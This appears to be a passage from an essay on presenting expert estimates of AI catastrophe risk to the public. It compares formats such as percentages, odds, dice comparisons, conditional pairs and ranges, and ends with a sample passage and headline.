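The bare percentage is the easiest to remember and repeat, but it leaves out the assumption about rapid progress, and readers may think it is as well founded as an unemployment rate. Readers who round small risks down to nothing may ignore it. The insurance and warranty experiments are reasonable evidence that people do this, although they involved ordinary losses, not mass death.

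Writing a 4% risk of AI catastrophe as 1 in 25 will probably make it feel larger, since the COVID-19 experiments covered probabilities of this size. Comparing it to a die roll and an asteroid impact should help readers distinguish 4% from 0.4%, if Kunreuther and colleagues' finding about chemical plants holds for AI. But the odds of a die roll are known, unlike those of an AI catastrophe, and readers who remember that astronomers soon ruled out almost any chance of the asteroid hitting may expect the AI risk to vanish too.

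Unlike a single figure, the conditional pair lets readers see what the risk depends on and revise their estimate as AI progresses. But they may forget the conditions and remember only the 10%, or average the two figures to get 6%, which would be right only if slow and rapid progress were equally likely. The Forecasting Research Institute misreported its own panel's answers about these scenarios, so ordinary readers could easily make mistakes too. None of the format experiments tested conditional pairs.

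A spread from 2% to 12% shows that experts disagree, but readers may pick the end they prefer or treat those figures as the limits of expert opinion, even though individual estimates differ far more than group medians. There is fairly strong evidence, including from studies of probability ranges, that people read ranges differently. It is less clear how they interpret a gap between two groups of experts. Cameron's students relied more on their own first guesses when the forecasts were further apart, so a wide spread may lead some readers to ignore the experts.

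The Belief and Plausibility figures have the weakest support. Nobody asked the panel how much evidence was missing, so the 90% figure for missing evidence is invented. If it were 50%, the Belief would be 2% and the Plausibility 52%, and the probability would still be 4%. Readers who take 90.4% as the chance of catastrophe would overestimate it more than twentyfold.

Some of these formats work better together. The experiments support putting a number beside a word, a best estimate beside a range and comparisons on either side of a small probability. A short passage can do most of this:

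On a 2026 expert panel, the median estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was about 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For comparison, the chance of rolling two sixes with a pair of dice is about 3%, and of rolling a six with one die about 17%. Other groups of experts have given higher and lower estimates. These estimates are judgments, because there are no past cases to count.

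That is too long for a headline, and an editor in a hurry would probably shorten it to "Experts see 10% chance of AI catastrophe". The headline "AI catastrophe risk is 2% or 10%, depending on pace of progress, say experts" is only a little longer and keeps the condition.
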